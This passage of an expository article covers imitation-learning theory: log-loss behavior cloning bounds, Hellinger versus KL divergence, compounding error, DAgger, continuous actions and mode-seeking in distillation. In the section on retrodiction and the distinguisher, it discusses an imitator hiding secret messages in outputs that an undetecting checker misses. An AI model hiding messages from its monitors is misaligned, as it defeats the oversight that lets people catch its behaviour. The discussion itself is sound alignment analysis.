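If the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation, the fast rate applies to every departure from it, because every departure is an unhuman action. Foster and colleagues prove that if total scores lie between 0 and R, the imitator's average score falls short of such a demonstrator's by at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n. With R = 1 and the numbers above, this bound is 1.5 points.

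Human demonstrators vary their actions, and for them Foster and colleagues prove a bound with a slow term of order √(σ²·log(|Π|/δ)/n) plus a fast one. The variance σ² measures how much the expected score depends on which of their usual actions the demonstrator chooses. If employees greet customers in two ways that lead to equally good outcomes, σ² is zero, and copying the proportions slightly wrong doesn't change the expected score. If one greeting usually goes much better, the proportions do affect the score, and the slow term returns. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on σ² is unavoidable in general, even for a learner that can ask the demonstrator what to do during training.

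A million policies is a tiny class by modern standards. The weights of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters can take 2 to the power of 16 billion values, so log |Π| is about 11 billion. It would take more than 11 billion conversations for the bound to fall below 2, the largest value Hel² can take. Foster and colleagues reduce the count by treating policies with nearly equal log-probabilities as one, which also allows infinite classes. For simple policies with d adjustable parameters, this gives a bound on Hel² of about d/n, up to logarithmic factors. *The Coverage Principle* acknowledges that such counts are conservative for modern networks. For a large language model, then, the theorem is more useful for showing which divergence log loss controls, and how fast it shrinks with more data, than for estimating Hel².

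### Why the bound is not in forward KL

Minimizing forward KL gives a guarantee in a different divergence because a sample can lack something the human does. *The Coverage Principle* illustrates this with a demonstrator that has two actions, one of them rare, and a learner that can match any frequency. If employees escalate one conversation in 10,000 to the legal department, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 logged conversations contain no escalation. Maximum likelihood then assigns escalation zero probability, which makes forward KL infinite, while squared Hellinger distance is only about 0.0001.

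For every sample size n, there is some chance that the rare action is absent from the data, so the expected forward KL is infinite. Hel², however, is at most 2, so an unlikely bad sample adds little to its average. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* uses such a bound to turn the high-probability guarantee into a guarantee on the average, of order log(n|Π|)/n.

The proof also works without any lower limit on the imitator's probabilities, as Rohatgi and colleagues stress. A policy that never escalates has infinite average log loss over all human conversations, but if the logs contain no escalation, its loss on them is slightly lower than the staff's. So a proof can't rely on the loss on the logs being close to the true average. The argument above needs only the weaker fact that policies far from the human in Hellinger distance are unlikely to fit the logs well.

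A Hellinger bound still limits how much of the staff's behaviour can be missing from the assistant's. If a conversation τ is at least 100 times as likely under the staff (P) as under the assistant (Q), then √Q(τ) is at most √P(τ)/10, so τ adds at least 0.81·P(τ) to Hel². If Hel² is at most 0.0037, such conversations make up at most 0.45% of what the staff do. *The Coverage Principle* proves a finer bound for maximum likelihood. One part of it shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the threshold ratio (100 here). Another accounts for behaviours that the logs happened to lack, and a lower bound shows that maximum likelihood can't avoid this part in general.

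Bounding forward KL requires assuming that the imitator's probabilities stay away from zero. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) assumes that every policy in the class gives every action at least some probability γ in every situation. Such a class can't contain a human who never deletes accounts, so the paper instead requires the class to contain a slightly randomized version of the human. When there are finitely many situations and actions, the paper uses *add-one smoothing*, which adds 1 to the number of times each action appears in the logs for a situation, then turns the counts into probabilities. With S situations and A actions, forward KL falls roughly as SAH/n.

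The inequality KL ≤ (2 + log V)·Hel², where V is an upper bound on P/Q, shows roughly how much larger forward KL can be than Hel². If the imitator gives every possible reply a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, then over five replies P/Q is at most 10²⁰, whose logarithm is 46. The earlier Hel² value of 0.0037 then implies a forward KL of at most 0.18 nats, assuming that a class with this floor still contains the human's policy. Foster and colleagues expect that the need for a floor and the factor of H in the smoothing result are inherent to KL.

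The probability floor is a questionable choice for anyone worried about actions no human would take, because it keeps their probability above zero along with that of rare human actions. Suppose an assistant can approve a refund, ask for a receipt, call a supervisor or delete the account, and the logs contain 10,000 refund requests with no deletions. Add-one smoothing works well for this short list of actions, giving deletion a probability of 1 in 10,004. It is unusable for raw text, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context that appears 100 times in the logs, it would give at least 99.6% of the probability to tokens that no employee used there.

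Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain a forward KL bound from a different kind of restriction. They infer a reward that would explain the human's behavior, then train a policy to earn high reward while keeping its actions varied. If the reward is a bounded, weighted sum of known features, the excess forward KL falls as 1/n. Because the reward is bounded, the policy gives every action some probability. Unlike behavior cloning, the method needs access to the environment.

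### Retrodiction and the distinguisher

People working on AI alignment discussed scoring imitators by log-probability well before these bounds for imitation learning appeared. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page on a wiki that hosted early alignment writing, considers a system that learns to answer questions as a human would. It uses the term *retrodiction* for scoring the imitator by the log of the probability that its distribution over answers gave to the human's actual answer. The alternative is to use a *distinguisher*, a second system that classifies answers as the human's or the imitator's, and to reward the imitator when its answers are misclassified as the human's.

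A distinguisher can miss important differences. In Arbital's example, humans supply photos of cat drawings, and the imitator supplies similar photos with messages hidden in them. If the distinguisher can't detect the messages, the imitator isn't penalized for including them. Arbital lists the absence of this problem as the advantage of retrodiction. An imitator that always hid a message would give very little probability to ordinary human photos, so its log loss would be very high. But hiding a message in 1% of photos raises log loss by only about 0.01 nats per photo compared with an otherwise identical policy without messages. Over 10,000 photos, the difference adds up to 100 nats, so training would almost certainly select the policy without messages if the class contained it. Someone who looked only at the final loss would probably not notice the messages.

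One of Arbital's two objections to retrodiction is the closely related point that the score doesn't readily show whether a model is bad in absolute terms. Suppose humans always solve the Sudoku puzzles they receive and the imitator can't. A distinguisher can catch the failure immediately by checking the solutions. A developer can't readily see it in the log loss, because they don't know the human's entropy and so have nothing to compare the loss with. For Sudoku, the developer can easily fix this by training with log loss and checking the imitator's solutions separately. This is much harder for tasks where nobody can write the check.

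The other objection is computational. With a distinguisher, any efficient imitation of the human can score well. With log loss, the model must assign high probability to what the human does, and according to Arbital, there is no known guarantee that this can be done efficiently whenever efficient imitation is possible. For example, a person might secretly pick two large primes and write down their product. A program can easily imitate this by picking two primes of its own. But to give the person's number the right probability, it would have to recognize products of two large primes, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. A class of fast next-token predictors might therefore not contain the human's policy, even though a fast program could imitate the human perfectly, and the Hellinger bound above would not apply.

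## Why the log-loss guarantee need not worsen with task length

The Hellinger bound for log-loss training depends on the number of logged conversations and the size of the policy class, but not on the number of replies in a conversation. Older theory led researchers to expect the bound to worsen as conversations got longer, because of *compounding error*, in which one mistake leads to others. For example, if an assistant invents a discount code in its second reply, the customer may then try to redeem it. No logged conversation contains that situation, so each later reply is likely to be worse than the last.

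### Counting mistakes reply by reply

Ross and Bagnell analysed behavior cloning in 2010 by counting mistakes at each step. Suppose the staff's replies are deterministic, and let the imitator's error rate ε be how often its reply would differ from theirs in the situations the staff reach, averaged over the H steps. The chance of at least one mistake in a conversation is then at most Hε. Nothing is known about how the imitator behaves after its first mistake, so Ross and Bagnell assume it loses the whole score. If total scores lie between 0 and R, the expected loss is at most R·H·ε.

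When each conversation gets a single score at the end (*sparse rewards*), R is fixed and this bound grows in proportion to H. When every reply earns between 0 and 1 point (*dense rewards*), R can be as large as H, and the bound becomes H²ε. Ross and Bagnell also constructed a three-situation problem where the loss is of this size. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which trains language models to operate websites, still gives the quadratic argument as the classic reason for collecting supervision in the situations that the student reaches.

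DAgger (Ross et al., 2011) does this. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how it works: the imitator acts, an expert gives the correct action for each situation the imitator reached, the imitator is retrained with those answers added to its data, and the cycle repeats. The training data now includes the customer with the invented discount code and an employee's reply.

How much DAgger helps depends on how much damage one mistake does. Foster and colleagues define a *recoverability* parameter μ, the most points a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's loss is of order μH·log|Π|/n. If any mistake loses at most one point once an employee takes over, the loss grows only linearly with H, even when every reply is scored. If one deleted account ruins the rest of the conversation whoever takes over, μ can be as large as H,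 and the loss again grows quadratically. DAgger also takes up the expert's time, because employees have to annotate conversations they never had.

### Counting whole conversations

The older argument combines two bounds. The first is that training on n conversations reduces the error rate ε to about log(|Π|/δ)/n, and the second is the R·H·ε bound above. Each is tight, but in different circumstances.

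An error rate of 1/n is hard to detect when the mistakes cluster. Suppose a rare kind of customer appears in one conversation in n, and the assistant gets every reply to that customer wrong. The logs may well contain no such customer, but only one conversation in n goes wrong, so the loss is about R/n, without a factor of H. The factor of H appears when the mistakes are spread out, at most one per conversation. Then H conversations in every n contain a mistake, about H of them show up in the logs, and training would have rejected the policy.

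Counting the conversations that contain a mistake, instead of the mistakes, removes the extra factor. Foster and colleagues prove that for a deterministic demonstrator and any imitator,

expected loss ≤ 4R · Hel²(P,Q).

The proof is short enough to follow in terms of the support staff.

1. **Compare drafts.** The staff hold a conversation, and at every turn the assistant drafts a reply that nobody sends. Let ρ be the probability that at least one draft differs from the reply the staff sent.
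2. **Swap the roles.** Now the assistant sends the replies and the staff write the drafts. The probability of a difference is still ρ. To see why, consider a conversation in which every draft matches. Its probability is a product of the customer's probabilities, the staff's probabilities for those replies and the assistant's probabilities for the same replies, and this product is the same whoever pressed "send".
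3. **Bound the loss.** Conversations in which every draft matches contribute equally to both expected scores. The others cost at most R each, so the expected loss is at most R·ρ.
4. **Connect ρ to Hellinger distance.** When the assistant is sending, a mismatch means that the conversation contains a reply the staff would never have given. The earlier Hellinger bound for events that never happen under the human then gives ρ ≤ Hel².

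The factor of H in the older analysis comes from the second step. The logs show only situations that the staff reach, while the loss arises in situations that the assistant reaches. Because ρ is symmetric, we can switch from one to the other without loosening the bound. In the fourth step, Foster and colleagues use a different argument and get ρ ≤ 4·Hel², but the event bound shows that the factor of 4 is unnecessary.

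The argument allows for the worst compounding of errors, since its third step counts the entire score as lost as soon as one reply differs. The logs limit the share of conversations in which this happens, however long the conversations are.

Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suspected that error amplification fundamentally limits language models that predict one token at a time. A model with a fixed 0.1% chance of a mistake at each token would make at least one mistake in 63% of its 1,000-token answers, but the chance needn't stay fixed as answers get longer. A deterministic policy that goes wrong in 63% of conversations would match all of 20 logged conversations with a probability of about one in 500 million, so even a small set of long demonstrations rules it out. Foster and colleagues expect that the amplification people observe comes from difficulty making Hel² small, for example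 because of the architecture, the data or the optimization.

### Why squared Hellinger and not total variation

If the theorem used total variation instead of Hel², it would be trivial, because it would only restate the earlier bound for harm scores on a scale from 0 to R. That earlier bound holds for any demonstrator.

It would also give the slower rate from the previous section, 1/√n instead of 1/n. With the earlier limit of 0.0037 on Hel², the loss bound would be 6.1% of R instead of 0.37%. If each reply earns up to one point, the number of conversations needed to keep the expected loss below one point grows as H² with the 1/√n rate and as H with the 1/n rate.

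The fast rate depends on the demonstrator being deterministic, so that any action that differs from the demonstrator's is one the demonstrator would never take in the same state. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) state this condition as a bound on total variation, which is, up to a constant, at most Hel² for a deterministic demonstrator but only at most Hel in general.

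### The bound at different lengths

The theorem and the guarantee for log-loss training together give the loss bound from the previous section, 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n. The table compares this bound with the older one, R·H·log(|Π|/δ)/n, for a million policies, 10,000 conversations and δ = 0.01.

| Replies per conversation | Older bound on the loss | Foster and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% of R | 1.5% of R |
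| 50 | 9.2% of R | 1.5% of R |
| 500 | 92% of R | 1.5% of R |
| 1,000 | 184% of R | 1.5% of R |

The older bound is lower in the first row only because its constant is smaller. In the last row it is vacuous, since no policy can lose more than R.

Foster and colleagues show that counting mistakes gives the same rate as log loss if the demonstrator and every policy in the class are deterministic and training picks a policy that makes no mistakes on the logs. If training falls short of the optimum, either objective adds a loss of order R times the shortfall, measured per conversation. Foster and colleagues regard mistake counting as more fragile because an error rate of ε on the logs can lead to a loss of R·H·ε, whereas a log loss within ε of the best possible adds only about R·ε. The extra factor of H arises because their error rate is an average over the steps and their log loss is a total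 for the conversation. The clearer advantage of log loss is that it also works for demonstrators who vary their actions.

### Where the horizon comes back

The bound is a percentage of R. If each reply can earn up to one point, R equals H, so the loss can grow linearly with the length of the conversation. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even if it queries the expert as DAgger does and each mistake lowers the reward by only one point.

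Their example amounts to a shop with two kinds of customer. Replies to ordinary customers earn nothing. A rare customer appears in one conversation in 56n, and in that conversation one of two possible replies earns a point at every turn. The staff know which reply it is, but the learner doesn't. After n conversations, the learner has a 98% chance of never having met a rare customer, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess loses all H points. Querying the staff doesn't help, because the learner has no rare customer to ask about.

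A learner can do better in a modified example that adds a situation the expert never enters, but where the expert's answer would reveal the right reply. If the learner deliberately enters that situation and asks the expert, it needs only a handful of conversations. DAgger doesn't look for such situations, so it doesn't benefit from the addition.

The bound can also depend on the horizon through log|Π|. A transformer uses the same weights for every token, so log|Π| need not grow with the number of tokens. If a company trained a separate policy for each reply, the logarithms would add up. With a million candidates for each of five replies, the bound rises from 1.5% to 6.0% of R, and for conversations of 1,000 replies it is vacuous. When policies don't share parameters across steps and rewards are dense, the loss can be quadratic in H, and earlier work had shown that no method restricted to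 logged data can avoid this. DAgger does help here, because its bound replaces R with μ. Foster and colleagues point out that almost all empirical work on imitation learning shares parameters across steps.

When the policy class is infinite, the guarantee still depends on the task length H, even with shared parameters. This is because the proof treats policies as distinct if their log-probabilities differ by more than about 1/H of the allowed error. For a policy with a fixed number of parameters, this adds only a term that grows as log H. For more flexible classes, the dependence can be polynomial in H, and the best possible rate is an open question.

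DAgger often does better than cloning in practice, even though online querying can't improve on log-loss cloning in general. Part of the reason may be that the published comparisons used other losses, such as hinge and squared loss. Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which DAgger wins for a reason unrelated to length. The expert's first action is random in a complicated way that takes a great deal of data to copy, but a simple second action can correct any first one. DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction, whereas a learner with only recordings has to imitate the first action. Horizon dependence can return when the policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy.

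### Demonstrators who vary their actions

Comparing drafts does not work for real employees. If an employee uses each of two greetings half the time, a perfect copy will often draft the one the employee didn't send. The probability ρ is then large even though Q = P.

For such demonstrators, Foster and colleagues' bound has the slow and fast terms from the previous section. In terms of Hel², it is

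√(6σ²·Hel²) + a term of order R·Hel², up to a logarithm.

The variance σ² is a sum over steps. Each step contributes the squared change in the expected final score when the demonstrator's choice becomes known, averaged over human conversations. Foster and colleagues show that this sum is never more than the variance of the total score, which is at most R². When each conversation receives a single score between 0 and 1, σ² is therefore at most 1 however many steps there are, and the guarantee is again independent of length.

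When every reply can earn a point, the bound depends heavily on how the demonstrator's choices affect the score. Suppose conversations have 1,000 replies and Hel² is again 0.0037. If each reply earns or misses its point according to an independent 50/50 choice by the demonstrator, σ² is 250 and the first term is only 2.4 points out of 1,000. The second term adds a few points, multiplied by a logarithm and a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. If instead one such choice, the opening greeting, decides whether the whole conversation earns 1,000 points or none, σ² is 250,000 and the first term is 74 points. The elementary bound R·Hel is lower in this second case, at 61 points, so the theorem is useful mainly when no single choice decides much of the score.

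The matching lower bound for the second case shows that, for any σ² between H and H², there is a problem in which every learner has at least a one-in-eight chance of losing an amount of order √(σ²/n). At σ² = H², the number of demonstrations needed for a useful policy grows as H², whereas with a deterministic demonstrator it grows only as H. With a varied demonstrator, growth is still linear in H if no single action can change the expected score by more than a fixed amount μ̃ in either direction, because σ² is then at most μ̃²H.

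All these results compare the imitator with the demonstrator as recorded, including any slips. A company would usually prefer an assistant that matches its staff when they make no slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* models this with a demonstrator who follows a clean policy but at each step has a probability η of doing something else. To match the clean policy's score from recordings alone, a learner needs a number of conversations that, in the worst case, grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), even if it knows η and how the slips are distributed. With slips at 1% of steps, this factor is 1.07 for five steps and about 24,000 for 1,000 steps. Only about one in 23,000 recordings of 1,000 steps has no slips. If the learner can query the noisy demonstrator in the situations it reaches itself, the requirement grows only polynomially with H.

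### Four experiments with different horizons

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on four tasks. In each task, they used a neural network as the demonstrator, recorded n runs of H steps each, and trained a second network on the recordings with log loss. The second network had the same architecture but random starting weights, so the policy class contained the demonstrator's network. They rescaled the scores so that the demonstrator's average was at most 1 at every horizon, which makes this a test with sparse rewards.

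In Walker2d, a two-legged figure has to walk to the right in a physics simulator. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots at approaching enemies. The researchers used deterministic demonstrators in both and varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps. In Walker2d, the imitator's loss was roughly the same at every horizon. In BeamRider, it fell slightly as the horizon grew, probably because longer recordings contain more data. A 500-step recording has ten times as many pairs of situation and action as a 50-step one.

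These two tasks were chosen because they don't get harder with length. Walking for 500 steps takes the same skill as walking for 50. This makes them a clean test of the theorem, but many longer tasks are also harder.

In the third task, a small language problem, the model received the start of a string made of three kinds of bracket and had to close all the open brackets in the right order, using exactly H more symbols. It scored 1 if the finished string was valid and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator and imitator were both small, six-layer GPT-2-style transformers. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the imitator's loss increased with H.

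Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to the demonstrator, which needs a more complex policy to close longer strings correctly. They used the product of the sizes of the network's weight matrices as a proxy for complexity, and it increased with H. In the fourth task, a simple driving game, the proxy and the loss both increased only slightly. The explanation is consistent with the theorem, which allows the loss to grow whenever Hel² grows. The evidence for it is indirect, however, because the proxy measures the demonstrator's weights and not the distance between P and Q. For a company whose longest conversations are also its hardest, the bracket task is probably a better guide than the walking figure.

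The experiments also don't show that log loss was responsible for the good results. On Walker2d and the driving game, training with squared error worked about as well. The clearest difference between the two losses was in how well the validation loss predicted the imitator's score during training. In one Walker2d run with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps, it predicted the score well under log loss but less reliably under squared error, where several policies had similar validation losses and quite different scores. The estimated Hellinger distance predicted the score well under either training loss.

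### When actions are continuous

The Hellinger guarantee for deterministic demonstrators breaks down when actions are continuous, like a driver's steering angle, rather than chosen from a finite list, like a support assistant's tokens. Suppose that on every drive a situation arises in which the human steers by exactly 10° and the imitator by exactly 10.01°. The event "the angle is exactly 10°" then has probability 1 under the human and 0 under the imitator. The total variation between the two is therefore 1 and Hel² is 2, the same values they would take if the imitator had turned the other way.

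Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider a learner that sees n exact values of an unknown function whose slope never exceeds 1. It can predict new values to within about 1/n, but for the hardest such functions, the expected share it gets exactly right is zero, however large n is. A loss bound of 4R·Hel² then equals 8R, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed R. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise calls the log-loss guarantee vacuous for deterministic experts with continuous actions.

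Strictly speaking, this also applies to the Walker2d experiment, where the actions are continuous and the demonstrator always played the mean of its action distribution. With continuous actions, the Hellinger distance between two policies can vary only if both are random, so the theorem doesn't explain the low loss in this experiment.

Enough randomness in the human's actions can keep the guarantee useful over a long task. Suppose the human's steering is normally distributed around 10° with a standard deviation of 1°, and the imitator's has the same spread but is centred 0.01° too far to one side at every step. The forward KL is then 0.00005 nats per step, or 0.05 nats over 1,000 steps, so Hel² is at most 0.05. If both standard deviations are 0.01° instead, the same offset gives 500 nats over 1,000 steps and a Hel² of almost 2, although a passenger would notice no difference between the two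 imitators' errors.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that measuring the error in degrees instead doesn't restore the guarantee, because small errors of this kind can compound. They construct control problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, whether the expert is in control or nobody is. Even so, if an imitator is also smooth and its randomness doesn't depend on the situation, its error in operation can be larger than the achievable training error by a factor of order 1.05^H, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 11 at 50 steps, 130 at 100 and 17,000 at 200.

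The construction has two possible machines, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own machine stable but would destabilize the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which machine the learner has. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines but wouldn't imitate either expert. A smooth imitator that copies the expert well will therefore destabilize one of the machines, where its small errors grow exponentially. The result applies to every method that learns from recordings alone. If the machine itself can be unstable, exponential growth is unavoidable even for imitators that aren't smooth.

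For stable machines, plain behavior cloning works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible situations. The lower bound also doesn't cover more complicated policies, such as *diffusion policies*, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, or *action chunking*, which predicts several actions at once and carries them out without taking a new observation in between. In a simulation of the difficult system, cloning with squared error drifted far off course. A diffusion policy did better, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight did better still.

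Chunking shortens the horizon, since a policy that decides every eight steps makes an eighth as many decisions, but this common explanation for its success is incomplete. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that cloning error can grow as fast as 2^H in the horizon H, and that predicting the demonstrator's actions from past states reduces the growth. A policy that acts on delayed observations gets the same reduction as a chunked one without making fewer decisions.

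Another approach is to round the actions to a finite list, as many robot models built on transformers do. Log loss then works as it does for text, but the rounding adds an error that more data won't remove, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this error too can compound exponentially. Cao and Xie prove that its effect grows only polynomially with H if the machine is stable and a slight change in the situation changes the probabilities of the rounded actions only slightly. Both conditions concern the machine and the policy outside the recorded situations, so a small divergence on the recordings can't establish them. A learned rounding scheme can be very accurate on the human's data and still violate the second condition, causing large losses. Cao and Xie find that rounding to evenly spaced values works better.

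## What each objective does when the imitator cannot copy the human

The Hellinger guarantee for log-loss training requires a policy class that contains the demonstrator's policy. Many imitators don't meet this requirement because the network is too small, its policies have the wrong form, or a robot's arm is slower than a human's. More data won't fix this, and the errors that remain depend on which divergence the imitator minimizes.

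A *mode* is a peak in a distribution, such as one of two routes that a driver commonly takes. Textbooks call forward KL *mode-covering* because an imitator that minimizes it tends to spread over everything the human does. They call reverse KL *mode-seeking* because an imitator that minimizes it tends to concentrate on part of what the human does. The standard illustration uses a very restricted imitator, and other kinds of imitator don't always behave this way.

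### Steering around an obstacle

Suppose a human driver approaches an obstacle and steers left or right with equal probability. The steering value is normally distributed around −1 for left and +1 for right, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each case. The car hits the obstacle if the steering value is between −0.5 and 0.5, which happens to the human about once in 3.5 million drives. The imitator's steering must follow a single normal distribution, which can have any mean and standard deviation.

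For a Gaussian imitator, log loss depends on the human's actions only through their mean and variance, so forward KL is lowest when the imitator matches both. The human's actions have mean 0 and variance 1² + 0.1² = 1.01. The imitator that minimizes forward KL therefore centers its actions on the obstacle, with a standard deviation of about 1, and hits it 38% of the time.

Reverse KL is lowest when the imitator copies one side exactly. Wherever this imitator goes, it is twice as likely as the human to go there, so its reverse KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats. It hits the obstacle as rarely as the human does, but it never goes to the other side.

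| | Mean 0, spread 1.005 | Mean +1, spread 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits the obstacle | 38% | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Passes on the left | 31% | practically never |
| Forward KL | 1.61 | 99.3 |
| Reverse KL | 18.2 | 0.69 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 1.02 | 0.59 |
| Total variation | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Hellinger distance and total variation are also lower for the one-sided imitator. However, total variation is 0.50 for any spread between 0.1 and 0.2 around +1, so it doesn't determine how safely that imitator drives. With a spread of 0.2, the car hits the obstacle in 0.6% of drives.

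An imitator that learns to pass an obstacle on only one side can still get past it. An assistant that has stopped asking colleagues for help has also lost only one of its human's modes, but that loss could matter a great deal. Training may also settle on the wrong mode. If the human goes right 90% of the time, the reverse KL is 0.11 nats for an imitator that copies only the right side and 2.3 nats for one that copies only the left. An imitator that starts near the left may still stay there, because moving gradually to the right would take it through steering values that the human practically never uses.

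A richer policy class removes the problem for both directions of KL. If the imitator can use a mixture of two Gaussians, its class contains the human's policy, so both KLs can reach zero. Dividing the steering range into forty intervals and learning a probability for each would work nearly as well.

### Two studies from 2019

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) used a similar example to argue for reverse KL in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*. They reasoned that in many tasks an imitator needs only one of the expert's ways of succeeding, so an objective that drops the others is safer than one that blends them all.

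They also assigned a divergence to each of three well-known algorithms. Behavior cloning minimizes forward KL. GAIL minimizes the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, the average of the KLs from P and from Q to an equal mixture of the two. It does this by training a classifier, much like the distinguisher in Arbital's proposal, to tell the expert's behaviour from the imitator's, and rewarding the imitator for behaviour the classifier labels as the expert's. DAgger, in their account, minimizes total variation.

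DAgger's assignment to total variation is the loosest and rests on an inequality. The total variation between whole trajectories is at most H times the average per-step total variation in the situations that the imitator reaches, and DAgger trains in such situations. Ghasemipour and colleagues instead write DAgger's objective as a forward KL, averaged over the situations from all its earlier rounds. Both descriptions can hold, because an algorithm can limit the total variation over the trajectory by minimizing a forward KL at each step. A reader therefore learns little about what a program computes from a label such as "the total variation method".

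In Ke and colleagues' smallest experiment, the expert takes actions a and b with equal probability and never takes c. The imitator can always take a, always take b, or use a mixed policy that takes a and b equally often and c the rest of the time. The two single-action policies have infinite forward KL, so minimizing forward KL selects the mixed policy, even if it nearly always takes c. The mixed policy has infinite reverse KL if it ever takes c, so minimizing reverse KL selects one of the single-action policies.

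Jensen–Shannon divergence falls in between, and which imitator scores lower depends on how often the leaky one takes c. The narrow imitator, which always takes a, is the expert's policy with half its probability removed. The expert's policy is itself the leaky imitator's mixed policy with c removed. In both cases, a symmetric f-divergence depends only on how much probability is removed. Jensen–Shannon, total variation and Hellinger distance are therefore all lower for the mixed policy whenever it takes c less than half the time. For example, a mixed policy that takes c 40% of the time is closer to the expert under all three, even though no expert would take c.

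The same pattern appeared on a three-by-three grid with an undesirable square in the centre, which the expert sometimes passes on one side and sometimes on the other. The researchers enumerated every policy in the class and calculated each one's divergence exactly. Reverse KL was lowest for a policy that kept to one of the expert's routes, while forward KL and Jensen–Shannon were lowest for one that went up between them.

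Their experiments on simulated robots couldn't test this argument because each expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a single way of moving, so there was no second mode to lose or blend. Training also got stuck so often that the researchers added some of the task's true reward to the imitation objective, with a weight of 0.2. With the added reward, the reverse-KL method did better than GAIL on three of the six robots and about equally well on the other three.

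Ghasemipour and colleagues credited the success of adversarial imitation mainly to matching the situations the expert visits. They also considered whether mode-seeking helps, since an imitator with little data might do better to stick to what the expert does most often. The table compares average scores for behavior cloning, AIRL, and FAIRL, their forward-KL version of AIRL. Each policy was trained on four demonstrations and scored while taking its most likely action.

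| Simulated robot | Behavior cloning | AIRL (reverse KL) | FAIRL (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

Behavior cloning and FAIRL both use a forward KL, yet FAIRL scores thousands of points higher, so the direction of the KL can't explain the gap. AIRL and FAIRL score much closer to each other, and the researchers report that either can beat the other with enough tuning. They conclude that their results neither support nor refute the hypothesis about mode-seeking, because a proper test would need experts with several ways of doing the task. The 2019 evidence that mode-seeking is safer comes from very small problems, where the policy class was chosen to make a good copy impossible.

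### The robot that can only succeed slowly

In the steering example, reverse KL at least gives an imitator that does the task. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a case in Arbital's *Against mimicry* where it doesn't. A human stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, but the pile collapses in the other 5% of trials. A robot meant to imitate the human can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over almost exactly as the human does.

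We count fast success, slow success and failure as three different outcomes. The human either succeeds quickly or fails, and the robot either succeeds slowly or fails. Failure is therefore the only outcome they share, and the robot can only choose how often to fail.

| How often the robot fails | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Squared Hellinger distance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | ∞ | ∞ | 2 | 1 |
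| 5% | ∞ | ∞ | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| 50% | ∞ | ∞ | 1.68 | 0.95 |
| Always | ∞ | 3.0 | 1.55 | 0.95 |

Reverse KL is finite only if the robot always fails, in which case it is log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. Hellinger distance is also lowest when the robot always fails. Total variation is the same at every failure rate from 5% upwards, so it doesn't distinguish a robot that fails as often as the human from one that never succeeds. Forward KL is infinite whatever the robot does. All four divergences take their worst possible value for the robot anyone would want, which succeeds slowly every time.

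An infinite forward KL gives no basis for choosing a policy, but after a small change to the example, minimizing forward KL selects a bad one. Suppose the robot can manage a fast success in at most 1% of trials. Forward KL is then lowest if the robot succeeds quickly in that 1% and fails in the other 99%. Slow success never appears in the human's data, so giving it probability does nothing to reduce the log loss.

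Christiano says that copying a human is appealing because the machine "never does anything you wouldn't do". A robot that always fails also meets that standard. He concludes that imitation no longer gives a useful guarantee once the machine can't match the human, and that we wouldn't want the machine to meet this standard anyway, because the right behaviour is then something the human never does.

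All four divergences treat outcomes as unrelated labels. A slow success is as different from a fast one as a collapsed pile is, because nothing in the formulas measures how similar two outcomes are. One way to supply that information is to record less of each trajectory. If the trajectory contains only whether the tower stands at the end, a robot that succeeds slowly but matches the human's 95% success rate has a divergence of zero on all four measures. But it then has to fail on purpose in the other 5% of trials, and someone has to decide that speed doesn't matter, which is the kind of judgement about the task's purpose that imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. Christiano falls back on optimizing a score, such as a rater's opinion of how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour, though he notes that maximization has its own problems.

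A language model may be in the robot's position when it can solve a problem only by writing out every step but learns from human solutions that skip most of them. A short wrong answer then resembles the human's short correct answer more closely, token by token, than a long correct answer does.

### Language models can have more than one mode

Researchers can compare the two directions of KL on language models through *distillation*, in which a small model (the student) learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). The teacher is the demonstrator, and because its probabilities are available, training can use either direction of KL at each token, which isn't possible with human demonstrators.

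The picture of a two-peaked teacher and a one-peaked student is still common in this field, and *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) uses it to explain the difference between the two objectives. Wu, Tao and colleagues dispute that it applies to language models in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024). A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so unlike a Gaussian, its output can give high probability to two very different tokens and almost none to anything else.

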